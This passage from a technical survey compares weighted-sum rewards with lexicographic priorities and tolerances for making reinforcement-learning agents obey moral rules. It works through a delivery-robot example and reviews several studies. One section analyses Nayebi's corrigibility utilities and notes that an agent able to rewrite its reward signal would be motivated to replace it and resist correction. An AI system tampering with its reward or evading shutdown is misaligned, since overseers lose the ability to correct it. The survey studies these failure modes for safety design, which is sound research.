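For the delivery robot, the task values run from 2 to 30 and the smallest gap in risk is 0.01, so any weight above 28/0.01 = 2800 is large enough to keep the order. This bound is cautious because it allows for a case where the smallest reduction in risk brings the largest loss of task value, which doesn't happen here. Moving from route B to route A loses 8 units of task value and lowers the risk by 0.01, which is 800 units lost per expected violation avoided. For the move from C to A, the rate is only 140. Any weight above 800 therefore makes A the best route.

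With a penalty of 100, the robot still drives through the crowded square, even though no route is worth more than 30 and every trip with a collision therefore scores worse than every trip without one. The robot chooses between policies by their average score, and route C incurs the penalty on only one trip in five, which lowers its average by 20. To put the policies in the right order, the designer has to divide the most the task can reward by the smallest difference in collision probability between policies, and set the penalty above the result.

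### One more route

Suppose the city opens a canal path, route D, on which the robot hits a pedestrian with probability 0.001 and the delivery is worth 9.

| | Routes A, B and C | Route D added |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap in risk | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Safe bound on the weight | 2,800 | 28,000 |
| Weight above which A wins | 800 | 7,000 |
| Choice at a weight of 1000 | A | D |

At a weight of 1000, route D scores 9 − 1 = 8 and route A still scores 2, so the robot switches to the riskier route. Even a more cautious weight of 3000 would not prevent this, because route D would still score 6.

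The rule is unchanged, and with the same weight of 1000 the robot still accepts a violation for more than 1000 units of task value. Route B yielded only 800 units per expected violation, so the robot rejected it and appeared to have a strict priority. Route D yields 7000, so the robot takes it.

A large weight does guarantee something about routes that the designer has never seen. The chosen policy must score at least as high as the safest one, so its extra risk, multiplied by $w$, can't exceed the range of task values:

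$$\text{extra risk} \;\le\; \frac{D}{w}$$

With a weight of 2800, the robot never takes more than 0.01 of extra risk, whatever routes the city opens, as long as the task values stay between 2 and 30. A weight of 28,000 lowers that limit to 0.001. The formula works for any bounded task values, even if there is no smallest gap between the routes' risks.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define alignment in nearly these terms. A reward is aligned if every policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best score leads to catastrophe with probability at most $\delta$. If a policy with no risk of catastrophe exists, a penalty of $(D+\varepsilon)/\delta$ is enough. But they note that the alignment problem as other researchers describe it requires both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to be zero. As $\delta$ shrinks towards zero, the required penalty grows without limit, unless the designer knows the smallest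 gap.

### Computing a sufficient weight

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) calculate the exact weight instead of using the cautious bound. Their ethical reward adds to the violation signals praise of up to +1 for a praiseworthy action, even one that no norm requires. A policy therefore counts as ethical only if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as possible. As in Neufeld's definition, an ethical-optimal policy is the ethical policy that does best on the agent's own task.

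The calculation has three steps. The first uses convex hull value iteration to find every value vector that is best under some positive weights. The second picks out the vectors with the highest and second-highest ethical values, the highest of which belongs to the ethical-optimal policy. The third finds the weight at which these two tie, checking every state. Above that weight, only ethical-optimal policies are best. For the delivery robot's trips, the method would compare routes A and B and return a weight of 800. After the canal path opened, it would compare A and D and return 7000.

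Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues try the method on a small game. An agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking the path. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The designers prohibit hitting the other agent and praise using the bin. Three policies are best for some weight:

| Policy | Own task | Ethical value | Best at weights |
|---|---|---|---|
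| Throw the garbage without regard for others | 4.67 | -0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Obey the norm, with half the possible praise | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

At a weight of 7 the second and third policies tie, since 1.43 + 7 × 0.12 and 0.59 + 7 × 0.24 both equal 2.27. The researchers chose a weight of 7.1 and trained an agent with ordinary Q-learning. In fewer than 1500 episodes, the agent settled on taking the garbage to the bin.

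Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also prove that a sufficient weight always exists in a finite MDP, provided that at least one ethical policy exists. This condition is strict, because a single policy has to avoid every violation and also collect the maximum praise. The ethical reward adds norm penalties and praise with equal weight. If an agent could earn three points of praise by breaking one norm, and none otherwise, breaking it would raise the ethical reward by 3 − 1 = 2, and a larger ethical weight would only increase this advantage. They also set aside moral dilemmas, in which the norms contradict each other.

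They look for the smallest weight that works because they want to change the environment as little as possible, but this also leaves the smallest margin. At 7.1, taking the garbage to the bin scores 2.294 and only obeying the norm scores 2.282, a difference of about half a percent. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) summarizes the method with the qualification that the agent must first learn a good enough approximation of the optimal policy. At this weight, an approximation that is off by 1% isn't good enough. With a weight of 20, the scores would be 5.39 and 3.83, and an imprecise learner would be much less likely to confuse the two.

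The first step, convex hull value iteration, takes the most computation. It needs a model of the environment, and it finds the value of the ethical-optimal policy, so the designer doesn't need the weight to find out what the agent should do. The weight is useful when the agent has no such model, or when the designer wants to train it with a standard algorithm.

### How weights perform in a larger game

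Designers of larger systems can't compute the convex hull, so they usually try several weights. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, did this in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. They counted each killing as a violation. Without a penalty, the agent scored about 37 and killed at least one animal in 95% of episodes. With the largest weights, it scored about 31 and killed almost no animals. They trained a second agent on a smoothed version of a thresholded lexicographic order, in which the game score counts only while the agent stays within its limit on killings. With a limit of zero, this agent also scored about 31, so the weighted sum did as well as the ranking for an outright ban.

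The methods gave different results when the rule allowed one killing per episode. The agent trained on this rule exceeded the limit in 0.4% of episodes and averaged 1.04 killings in its worst tenth of episodes. Among the weighted-sum agents, the one with the closest game score exceeded the limit in 13.8% of episodes and averaged 2.20 killings in its worst tenth. A weighted sum applies the same penalty to every killing, so it cannot permit the first and forbid the second.

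Singh and colleagues think this comparison favours the weighted sum, because its agent had the higher game score, 35.3 against 34.2. But that agent also killed more often on average, so part of the difference comes from a weight that was too low. A fairer comparison is with their Lagrangian agent, which adjusts its weight during training to keep the average number of killings near a set level. It scored 34.3, exceeded the limit in 1.3% of episodes and averaged 1.14 killings in its worst tenth of episodes. In a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut, the Lagrangian agent did much worse, exceeding the limit by more than one unit in 55% of episodes against 10%. This evidence is weaker because one training run collapsed and each setting had only three runs.

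### Five utilities and three gaps

With more than two priorities, each weight has to outweigh everything below it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, works this out for an AI assistant that should remain corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown by people. In the simplest version the assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for a human to approve it, or switch itself off. Its five utilities, from the highest priority to the lowest, are:

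1. deference, which is +1 for waiting and -1 for acting or switching off;
2. keeping the off switch working, from -1 to 0;
3. truthfulness, which is +1 if every message is true and -1 otherwise;
4. low impact, from -1 for a large loss of future options to 0 for none;
5. usefulness for the task, between $-B$ and $B$.

The assistant maximizes the sum of these utilities with decreasing weights $\alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0$, which must satisfy three gap conditions:

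$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

The third condition is the range of task values divided by the smallest gap, as in the two-objective derivation. Choosing a harmless message over a harmful one gains at least $|c_{\min}|$ on impact and loses at most $2B$ on the task. The first condition follows similarly. Waiting instead of acting gains 2 on deference and can lose up to 2 on truthfulness, 1 on impact and $2B$ on the task. Dividing by 2 gives the formula. The second weight appears in none of the conditions because an assistant that waits never disables the switch.

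If usefulness lies between -1 and 1 and every harmful impact scores -1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all three conditions, since 7 > 6.5, 4 > 2.5 and 3 > 2. If usefulness can reach 100, all three conditions fail, and the fourth weight would have to exceed 200 instead of being 3.

Mild harms, like large task rewards, force the weights up. Nayebi's proof has to cover every negative impact score, and the hardest case is the one closest to zero, so $c_{\min}$ must refer to the mildest harm rather than the worst. If the mildest impact scores -0.01, the fourth weight must exceed 200 even when usefulness never goes beyond 1. Measuring side effects more finely therefore requires larger weights.

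Nayebi proves that an assistant that maximizes this sum exactly will always wait for approval, tell the truth and choose the message with the least impact. A further theorem covers an assistant whose utilities are learned and slightly wrong. If $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the weighted sum and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the assistant falls short of the best policy, then

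$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \Big(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\Big)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the margin by which the weights satisfy one of the gap conditions, after multiplying out the fractions. For the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the margins are 1, 3 and 1, so the first bracket is 7/3. Each utility's error is multiplied by its weight, and the weights add up to 20. If each utility is off by at most 0.001 and the assistant plans perfectly, the bound on failure is about 19%. If each can be off by 0.01, the bound is above 100% and useless. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the bound, because the margins and the weighted errors both double.

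The abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, which training can make small on average. The theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible history, which is a much stronger condition. An assistant that searches for high scores is likely to find the histories where the error is large.

The guarantee weakens further when the assistant acts repeatedly. One changed action could then alter every later reward, and to allow for this Nayebi requires each margin to exceed

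$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\big)$$

With the example weights and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 3960, and the smallest margin is 1. The requirement can hold only if the discount factor is below 1/9. The third margin is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, and the four safety weights add up to more than $4\alpha_4$ because $\alpha_4$ is the smallest of them, so $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ must be less than 1. Nayebi gives a higher limit of 1/3, below which larger weights can meet the requirement, and writes that designers must otherwise clip the rewards. An assistant with a discount factor below 1/9 would give a reward two steps ahead at most about 1% of its full value. The requirement assumes the worst case, so an assistant that doesn't meet it may still behave well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

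Nayebi first argues that in an environment where the agent can rewrite its own reward signal, shutdown gives a reward of zero, and some catastrophes carry positive rewards, no scalar reward makes the agent corrigible in general. Nayebi then proposes keeping the five utilities separate and combining them "lexicographically by strict weight gaps". But an agent that maximizes a weighted sum is maximizing a scalar reward, so the impossibility proof applies to it too. If the five-utility assistant could replace its reward with a larger constant, it would have the same incentive to do so. The positive results hold because the off-switch game doesn't include that action and because the utilities explicitly reward waiting and honesty. Separate utilities still make it easier to find which one is wrong.

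### A "lexicographic" reward that reverses the order

Designers can also get the order wrong in a reward small enough to check by hand. In *EvoIdeator* (2026), researchers from Huawei and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam trained a small language model to write research proposals. A second model judged each proposal on nine yes-or-no criteria, five primary (such as feasibility and a sound method) and four secondary (such as writing and length). The researchers describe the reward as strictly lexicographic, so the model has to satisfy the primary criteria before the secondary ones count.

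Their printed formula works differently. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of primary and secondary criteria it meets.

| Primary criteria met | Reward with no secondary criteria | Reward with all four secondary criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | **7** |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
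| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones earns 7, while a proposal that meets all nine criteria earns only 5. A proposal that meets one primary criterion and all the secondary ones also earns 5. The researchers say that the full sum gives the model a denser signal early in training, and that the primary sum keeps secondary criteria from diluting the reward later. But switching from the full sum to the primary sum lowers the reward of a well-written proposal just as it becomes scientifically sound. The main text does not correct the formula, and its discussion of limitations repeats the claim that the scheme "strictly prioritizes scientific rigor".

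The results don't show that the weighted sum kept the order. The trained model's first drafts met about 1.5 of the five primary criteria on average, and its revised drafts met about 3.2. For drafts like these, the formula is mostly a count of how many of the nine criteria are met. The researchers attribute the model's weaker scores on innovation and length to the priority given to the primary criteria, but its innovation score was higher than the untrained model's both before and after revision.

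A weighted sum would have corrected the formula. The primary score changes in steps of 1 and the secondary score has a range of 4, so any weight above 4 on each primary criterion keeps the order. With a weight of 5, a proposal that meets four primary criteria and no secondary ones earns 20, while one that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones earns 19. The checklist sets both the step and the range, so the same weight works for every proposal on any subject.

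A weighted sum doesn't keep the order for every policy. Suppose each primary criterion is worth 5 points and each secondary criterion is worth 1. A model that always meets all four primary criteria and no secondary ones has an average reward of 20. Another model always meets all four secondary criteria but misses one primary criterion in one draft out of ten. It meets only 3.9 primary criteria on average, but its average reward is 5 × 3.9 + 4 = 23.5, so training would favour it.

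### Weights in new environments

To be sure that a weight keeps the order in a new environment, a designer needs an upper limit on the task value and a lower limit on the nonzero differences in rule value, and both must hold in that environment. The upper limit is easier to get, because the designer can cap the task reward for a whole episode. The lower limit is also easy to get when chance plays no part. For example, a software agent either deletes a protected file or doesn't, so options that differ in rule value differ by at least one whole violation, and a penalty above the cap is enough in every such environment. Driving among pedestrians has no lower limit, because a slightly wider turn may reduce the risk of a collision by one in a million or one in a billion.

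None of these experiments tested a weight in this way. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained their agent in the game they had used to compute the weight, and Singh and colleagues used the same game for training and testing. A more informative test would fix the weight first and then give the agent new options with smaller and smaller risks, as in the canal path case. Nayebi lists choosing weight gaps automatically as an open problem.

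Lexicographic Q-learning doesn't avoid the problem, because its tolerance also depends on an unknown smallest gap.

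## Whether tolerances let the tradeoff back in

A designer who doesn't know the smallest gap could set the tolerance to zero, but then tiny estimation errors determine the robot's choice, as they did at the junction with the quiet road and the back lane. More practice makes the estimates more accurate but exact ties rarer. Suppose two streets both carry a collision risk of 0.01. If the robot drives each street 10,000 times in a simulator, the two collision counts match only about 3% of the time. After a million trips on each, they match about 0.3% of the time, so the task reward almost never affects the robot's choice.

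Two streets stay exactly tied if the agent's value table starts at zero and neither street ever leads to a violation. Few real streets are that safe, and even when they are, a neural network will tend to estimate slightly different values for them.

Skalse and colleagues therefore require a tolerance above zero. They add that a designer could create one by storing the Q-values in a low-precision number format, which rounds nearby values to the same number. A common 16-bit format spaces numbers between 1 and 2 about 0.001 apart, so a programmer who chose it to save memory would also determine which differences in risk the robot ignores.

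### Inside and outside the band

Under a strict order, the delivery robot takes route A, which has no risk and is worth 2. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the rule, the robot accepts a risk of up to 0.01 for any gain, however small, and no gain raises that limit. Route B now counts as tied with A on the rule, so the robot takes B because it is worth 10. It would do the same if B were worth 2.01, but it would reject a route with a risk of 0.011 even if that route were worth 30 million.

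A weighted sum has the opposite strengths, as a few changes to the routes show:

| Situation | Choice with a weight of 1000 on the rule | Choice with a tolerance of 0.01 on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original routes | A | B |
| Route B worth only 2.01 | A | B |
| Route C worth 300 | C | B |
| All task values multiplied by 100 | C | B |

A robot with a tolerance on collision risk accepts a 0.01 risk of a collision for almost no extra reward. If it instead weighs collision risk against reward, it refuses that trade, but it drives through the crowded square, at a risk of 0.2, once the reward is large enough or someone changes the unit of measurement.

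Route B lies exactly on the edge of the band, so small errors in the estimates would push it in and out of the accepted set. The robot might then keep switching between A and B. Skalse and colleagues think endless switching is unlikely but can't rule it out.

### How small allowances add up

An agent that makes many decisions can use the tolerance at every one of them. In their Proposition 1, Skalse and colleagues bound the total loss. If the tolerance is $\delta$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the agent's return on the top objective eventually falls short of the best attainable return by at most

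$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Each action can be worse than the best one by up to $\delta$, and discounting multiplies the loss at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the total loss is at most $\delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 1, or one expected violation in discounted terms.

Skalse and colleagues give an example in which an agent loses this much. It has one state and two actions, one of which gives a reward of $\delta$ every time and the other none. Similarly, suppose the robot can either slow down at each corner or cut it, which saves a second and has a 0.01 chance of hitting someone. The Q-value for cutting a corner is calculated as if the robot will slow down at every later corner. Each cut therefore looks only 0.01 worse than slowing down and passes the filter, so the robot cuts every corner. Over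 100 corners it hits one person on average, and the chance of at least one collision is about 63%. If the first collision ends the run, no policy can lose more than 1, so a bound of 1 doesn't rule out any.

For a rule that counts violations without discounting, the formula divides by zero. If each run has at most $T$ decisions, adding up the losses still gives a bound of $T\delta$. The planner by Zhang and colleagues allows a small slack at every state, although it aims for a strict order. In one of their tests it plans up to 200 steps ahead, so its losses could reach 200 times the slack.

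To keep the extra risk of a 200-decision run below 0.01, a designer would need a tolerance of 0.00005 per decision. This helps only if the agent's risk estimates are equally precise, and measuring a risk of about 0.01 with a standard error of 0.00005 takes about four million trials of the action.

Proposition 1 covers only the first two objectives. Loosening the first filter gives the agent more options, so the second objective can't do worse than under the strict order, apart from its own tolerance. The third has no such protection. Suppose the robot ranks collisions first, damage to property second and filming people's homes third, and has two routes:

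| Route | Collision risk | Risk of property damage | Homes filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Back gardens | 0.005 | 0 | 40 |

Under a strict order, the robot takes the main road. With a tolerance of 0.01, both routes pass the collision filter. The robot then takes the route through the back gardens, which causes less property damage, and films 40 homes. It would take the same route if it filmed 40,000, because property damage decides the choice before privacy is compared. A designer with a long list of moral rules therefore has no guarantee for most of them.

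### Too tight or too loose

Wray and colleagues prevent this build-up of small losses by allowing each state only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the total slack, though they note that designers can relax this strong bound in practice. Wray and Zilberstein (2015) extend the approach to agents that can't fully observe their situation in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, and also prove correctness only "within strong slack bounds".

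The car example from Wray and colleagues shows how tight these bounds are. They allow ten seconds of slack in the expected travel time, which would leave a tenth of a second per intersection at a discount factor of 0.99. In their model, each road adds a fixed five seconds for lights, turns and traffic. A detour that added one short road might use little more than half of the total slack, but it would use about fifty times the slack allowed at the intersection.

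The delivery robot has the same difficulty. With a total tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, it may lose only 0.0001 in each state, so it must refuse route B even if B is the only risk it would take all day. If the designer raises the allowance to 0.01 per state, the robot can take route B, but it can also take a risk of that size in every other state. Both problems arise because a per-state allowance doesn't depend on how much of the total tolerance the agent has already used.

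Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein allowed larger slacks in 2015 but gave up the guarantees. According to Miura and colleagues, Pineda's team found that policies based on per-state slack can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

An alternative applies the slack to the whole journey. The planner finds the lowest attainable cost on the top objective and adds the slack to get a limit. It then minimizes the second cost within that limit, sets a limit for the second cost in the same way, and continues down the list. The problem becomes a series of constrained MDPs. The best policy may have to choose some actions at random, and finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

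Miura and colleagues compared the per-state and whole-journey methods. In a search-and-rescue task that prioritized rescue time over fuel, the per-state method's results changed in jumps as the slack grew, while the whole-journey method balanced the two more finely. In a car-racing task with three costs, the per-state method gave up no time on one track, although this made little difference to the other costs. On two other tracks, its results fluctuated more.

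Some fluctuation is possible even with an exact planner. More slack on the first objective can improve the best attainable result on the second. The limit on the second objective is set relative to that best result, so it becomes tighter, and the third objective may get worse. As in the example of the filmed homes, a designer who relaxes the first rule may do the most harm to the third.

### Fixed thresholds

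A fixed threshold is easier to check than a tolerance. "At most one collision in 10,000 trips" means the same on every map, and an outsider can check it by counting collisions. To check a tolerance of 0.0001 above the lowest attainable risk, the outsider also has to know that lowest risk.

But a designer who doesn't know what is attainable can easily set a threshold badly. If it is too strict for the environment, the robot never reaches it and the task reward never counts. If it is too lax, the robot uses up the permitted risk for any gain in task reward, however small, as it does inside a tolerance band. Miura and colleagues assume that, for some problems, people find it easier to say how far a result may fall short of the best than to set an absolute limit.

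This seems true for travel times but doubtful for injuries. A transport authority can publish the accident rate it will accept, but it would find it harder to say how far a robot may exceed a minimum that nobody has measured.

### A hidden price or a stated limit

Route B gains the robot 800 units of task value per expected collision. If B were worth 2.01, the gain would fall to one unit per expected collision. On this view, a tolerance is an implicit exchange rate, and a worse one than a weight, because nobody chose the rate and the robot will accept any rate above zero. A company that sends out 1000 such robots a day should expect ten collisions daily.

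The other view is that a tolerance is a limit that the task reward cannot change. With a weighted sum, raising the task rewards also raises the risk that the robot may take, whereas a tolerance lets the designer state the worst case before anyone has written the task reward. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) treats slack as equivalent to a budget. The paper arranges objectives in a network, where one can rank above several others that have no order among themselves, and attaches a budget to each link. A designer could then let the robot give up a little safety for an urgent medical delivery but none for a smoother ride.

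A tolerance limits the total loss on the higher-priority objective if the designer applies it to the whole run, but the robot will use up the entire tolerance for even the slightest gain on a lower-priority objective. The designer therefore has to decide whether that would be acceptable. It may be for noise complaints, but it surely isn't for collisions at a rate of one in a hundred trips.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use slack on the opposite side. Their agent has an imperfect model and may cause side effects that the model leaves out, so it learns a penalty for them from feedback. The agent's task comes first, and the slack is the amount of task performance it may give up to reduce side effects. With a slack of 20, the delivery robot could drop from 30 units of value to 10 and would take route B. With a slack of 28, it would take route A. The robot would still cause any harm that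 it could prevent only by giving up more task value than the slack allows. That may be acceptable for scuffed floors, but a ban on injuries has to rank above the task.

### Tolerances based on measured error

A tolerance absorbs errors in the estimates, but it also permits real losses. A designer can separate these effects by making the tolerance no larger than the measured error and shrinking it as the error falls.

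Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits*, base the tolerance on the uncertainty of the estimates. They study bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly from the same options and its choices don't affect its later situation. For each option, the algorithm calculates a confidence width $c$, the largest error the estimate is likely to contain. The first filter discards an option only if its estimate is more than $2c$ below the best one. If each estimate is within $c$ of the truth, the estimates of two equally good options differ by at most $2c$, so the filter keeps options that are tied for best. Both $c$ and the tolerance shrink as the agent gains experience.

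To set the tolerances of the later filters, Xue and colleagues also assume that a gain on a lower objective is never more than $w$ times the largest loss on a higher one. They need this bound because options that survive the first filter may be up to $4c$ worse than the best option on the top objective, and may do better on the second as a result. The second filter therefore has a tolerance of $(2+4w)c$, so that it doesn't discard the right option. For the delivery robot, $w$ must be at least 800, or 7000 once the canal path opens.

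The theory bounds the total shortfall on each objective over many rounds, both for this filter and for a weighted-sum learner. With two objectives, the weighted sum's bound for the rule, which is the top objective, contains a factor of 802, rising to 7002 after the canal path opens. The filter's bound contains a factor of about 1.4 in both cases. The filter's guarantee for the rule doesn't depend on how tempting the tradeoff is, but its guarantee for the second objective still does.

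But the theorem requires the algorithm to use a large enough $w$, so underestimating the tradeoff can still damage the top priority. Suppose the designer sets $w$ to 800, the canal path opens before learning starts, the estimates are accurate, and the width has shrunk to 0.001. The first filter has a tolerance of 0.002, so it discards routes B and C but keeps the canal path, which has a risk of 0.001. The second filter has a tolerance of about 3.2, so it discards route A, which is 7 units behind the canal path. The algorithm never reconsiders discarded options, so the robot has lost its only risk-free route. With $w$ set to 7000, the second tolerance would be about 28 and route A would survive.

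In simulations with three objectives and 10,000 rounds, the weighted sum had the smallest shortfall on the two lower objectives. The filter had a relatively large shortfall on the top objective, which Xue and colleagues attribute partly to an initial phase of exploration. They note that their bounds concern the worst case over long periods and don't predict which method performs best in a given run.

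The losses that a tolerance permits add up over the long run, which matters for a moral rule. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 collisions per trip permits 100 collisions in 10,000 trips and 10,000 in a million. With a shrinking tolerance, the bound grows only with the square root of the number of trips, so a hundred times as many trips allow ten times as many collisions. This result does not cover agents whose actions change their later situation. For those agents, Skalse and colleagues conjecture that a tolerance that shrinks at a rate tied to changes in the Q-values would lead to the right policy with high probability, but they did not pursue the idea because it would need more computation and theory.

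Experiments could show which view of a tolerance fits a particular agent. A tester could train a second agent on the rule alone and count both agents' violations over whole runs, since a count per decision would miss small shortcuts. The difference between the counts is the number of violations the tolerance adds in practice. The tester could then raise the reward for risky actions step by step. If the violations level off at the stated total, the tolerance works as a limit, but if they keep rising, the agent is trading violations for reward.

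Such an audit takes many runs when violations are rare. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 runs in a row without a violation. For a rate of one in a million, the tester needs about three million, so most testing for the gravest harms would have to happen in simulation.

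## What happens to the order in neural networks

The estimates for a junction with three exits fit in a table. A robot that steers by camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it can't look up its next action in a table. It needs a neural network, a formula with many adjustable parameters that turns the image into Q-values or directly into an action. Each parameter affects the output for many images. The robot can therefore use what it learned on one street on another, but its estimates are never exact, and training on one street can make it behave worse on the next.

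### What the theorems still guarantee

Skalse and colleagues prove that lexicographic Q-learning converges when its values are stored in a table. They also run the algorithm with neural networks, but their theorems don't cover that version. For their policy-gradient method, they prove two results about agents with a critic, a separate model that estimates future reward.

In one result, an agent whose critic is a weighted sum of fixed state features settles close to a local lexicographic optimum. The result requires, among other things, that there are finitely many states and that every state can be reached from every other under every policy. Taken literally, the second condition excludes irreversible harm, because nobody can return to the state before an injury. A simulator avoids the problem by starting a new run.

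In the other result, the policy and the critic are both two-layer neural networks. The agent comes close to a global lexicographic optimum, and the remaining error shrinks to zero as the networks become infinitely wide. This result requires more demanding conditions. For example, the networks must start from random weights of a particular kind, and the critic must be able to represent exactly the true Q-values of every possible policy.

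With a real network the error remains and acts like a tolerance. By the theorem, the agent's return on the rule is within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable, where $\varepsilon$ depends on how accurately the critic can represent the true values. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the delivery robot may settle on route B, which has a risk of 0.01, without contradicting the theorem. The designer does not choose $\varepsilon$, as they would an ordinary tolerance, and it is hard to determine. For the lower objectives, the bound also grows with the Lagrange multipliers, so it is loosest where the task and the rule conflict most.

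### Three environments

Skalse and colleagues tested a deep Q-learning version and two policy-gradient versions in three simulated environments. They compared these versions with three algorithms for constrained problems. One limits the average cost, one limits the probability of a high cost, and one looks for a policy whose average reward and average cost both lie within given ranges. They ran every algorithm ten times in each environment.

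In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe zone. All the lexicographic versions learned fairly safe policies, and so did two of the three constrained learners. Of these, the lexicographic version of deep Q-learning earned the most reward, about as much as ordinary learners that ignore the cost. The lexicographic policy-gradient versions reduced the cost further but earned less reward.

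In GridNav, the agent must cross a large grid to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, and one time in ten the environment moves it in a random direction. The deep Q-learning version was the safest but earned no reward. The policy-gradient versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained learners.

In Intersection, the agent drives a car through dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. All the algorithms crashed about as often as an agent that acts at random, but their rewards rose during training.

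The GridNav result has two possible explanations. Random moves can push the agent into an unsafe square, so every route to the goal may carry some risk. If so, a strict order requires the agent to stay away from the goal, even if it never earns any reward, and the agent followed the order correctly. Alternatively, the filter was too tight for the network's errors. The tolerance was 5% of the best Q-value, which may have been close to zero for the rule, so tiny errors may have decided the action before the task was considered. The networks in this environment had no hidden layers, so each output was a weighted sum of the inputs, and the result is weak evidence about deep networks under either explanation.

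A network can fail to follow the priority order because its errors exceed the tolerance, because training on the task changes parameters that the rule depends on, or because the agent never learns to keep the rule. These failures need different remedies, and each can go unnoticed while the reward curve rises.

### Errors larger than the tolerance

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how wide the range of workable tolerances is, between those too small to allow for a network's errors and those large enough to permit violations. Their method first trains a Q-network on the rule alone and then freezes it. While learning the task, the agent may not take any action that the frozen network rates more than a tolerance below the best one. In the test, the agent had to reach the top of a flat map without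 touching an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. They ran each tolerance with five random seeds.

| Tolerance | Obstacle | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.25 | Avoided | No improvement |
| 0.63 or 1.58 | Avoided | Considerable improvement |
| 3.98, 10 or 100 | Agent drives through it | Best performance |

Only two of the eight settings worked. Touching the obstacle carries a penalty of at least 10 in this environment, so with exact values and mild discounting, a tolerance of 3.98 should have excluded every collision. The collisions suggest that the network underestimated the penalty.

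Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the right tolerance is hard to estimate when the values come from a network. They recommend checking the network's output in key states and setting the tolerance to exclude the undesired actions. This is practical for one obstacle on a fixed map, but a city has too many key states to inspect. The range of workable tolerances is sometimes wider. In CartSafe, Skalse and colleagues raised the tolerance of the deep Q-learning version from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and its performance changed only gradually.

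*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses separate deep Q-networks for safety and speed, and accepts every action whose safety value is at least a fixed fraction of the best one. This rule works for positive values but fails for the negative values that violation signals produce. If the best action has a value of -1 and the fraction is 0.9, the cutoff is -0.9, so even the best action is rejected.

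Network errors also tend to be overestimates, because Q-learning updates with the highest estimate among the available actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, examined how this overestimation affects different ways of combining objectives. They used a small game in which a submarine trades time against treasure, with ten Pareto-optimal policies. Instead of training a network, they added errors to the true values by hand and recorded which policy an agent would then choose, 1000 times for each method and size of error.

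Adding the same error to every value never changed which policy ranked first under a weighted sum, because all the scores rose equally. Under a thresholded lexicographic order, a tiny error often changed the choice, and larger errors made almost every choice wrong. In one case the trip could take at most 13 steps. A 14-step policy rose from eighth place to first when the agent overestimated every value by 2.5, because the policy then appeared to meet the limit. When the errors differed between policies, all the methods did worse, including the weighted sum.

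Suppose the delivery robot's threshold allows a collision risk of 0.005, but its network underestimates the risk of every route by 0.005. Route B, with a true risk of 0.01, then appears to meet the threshold, and the robot takes it. A tolerance of 0.005 would prevent this because it compares B with the best route, A, and the same error in both cancels out. This is a reason to prefer tolerances to fixed thresholds when using networks, although a threshold is easier for outsiders to check.

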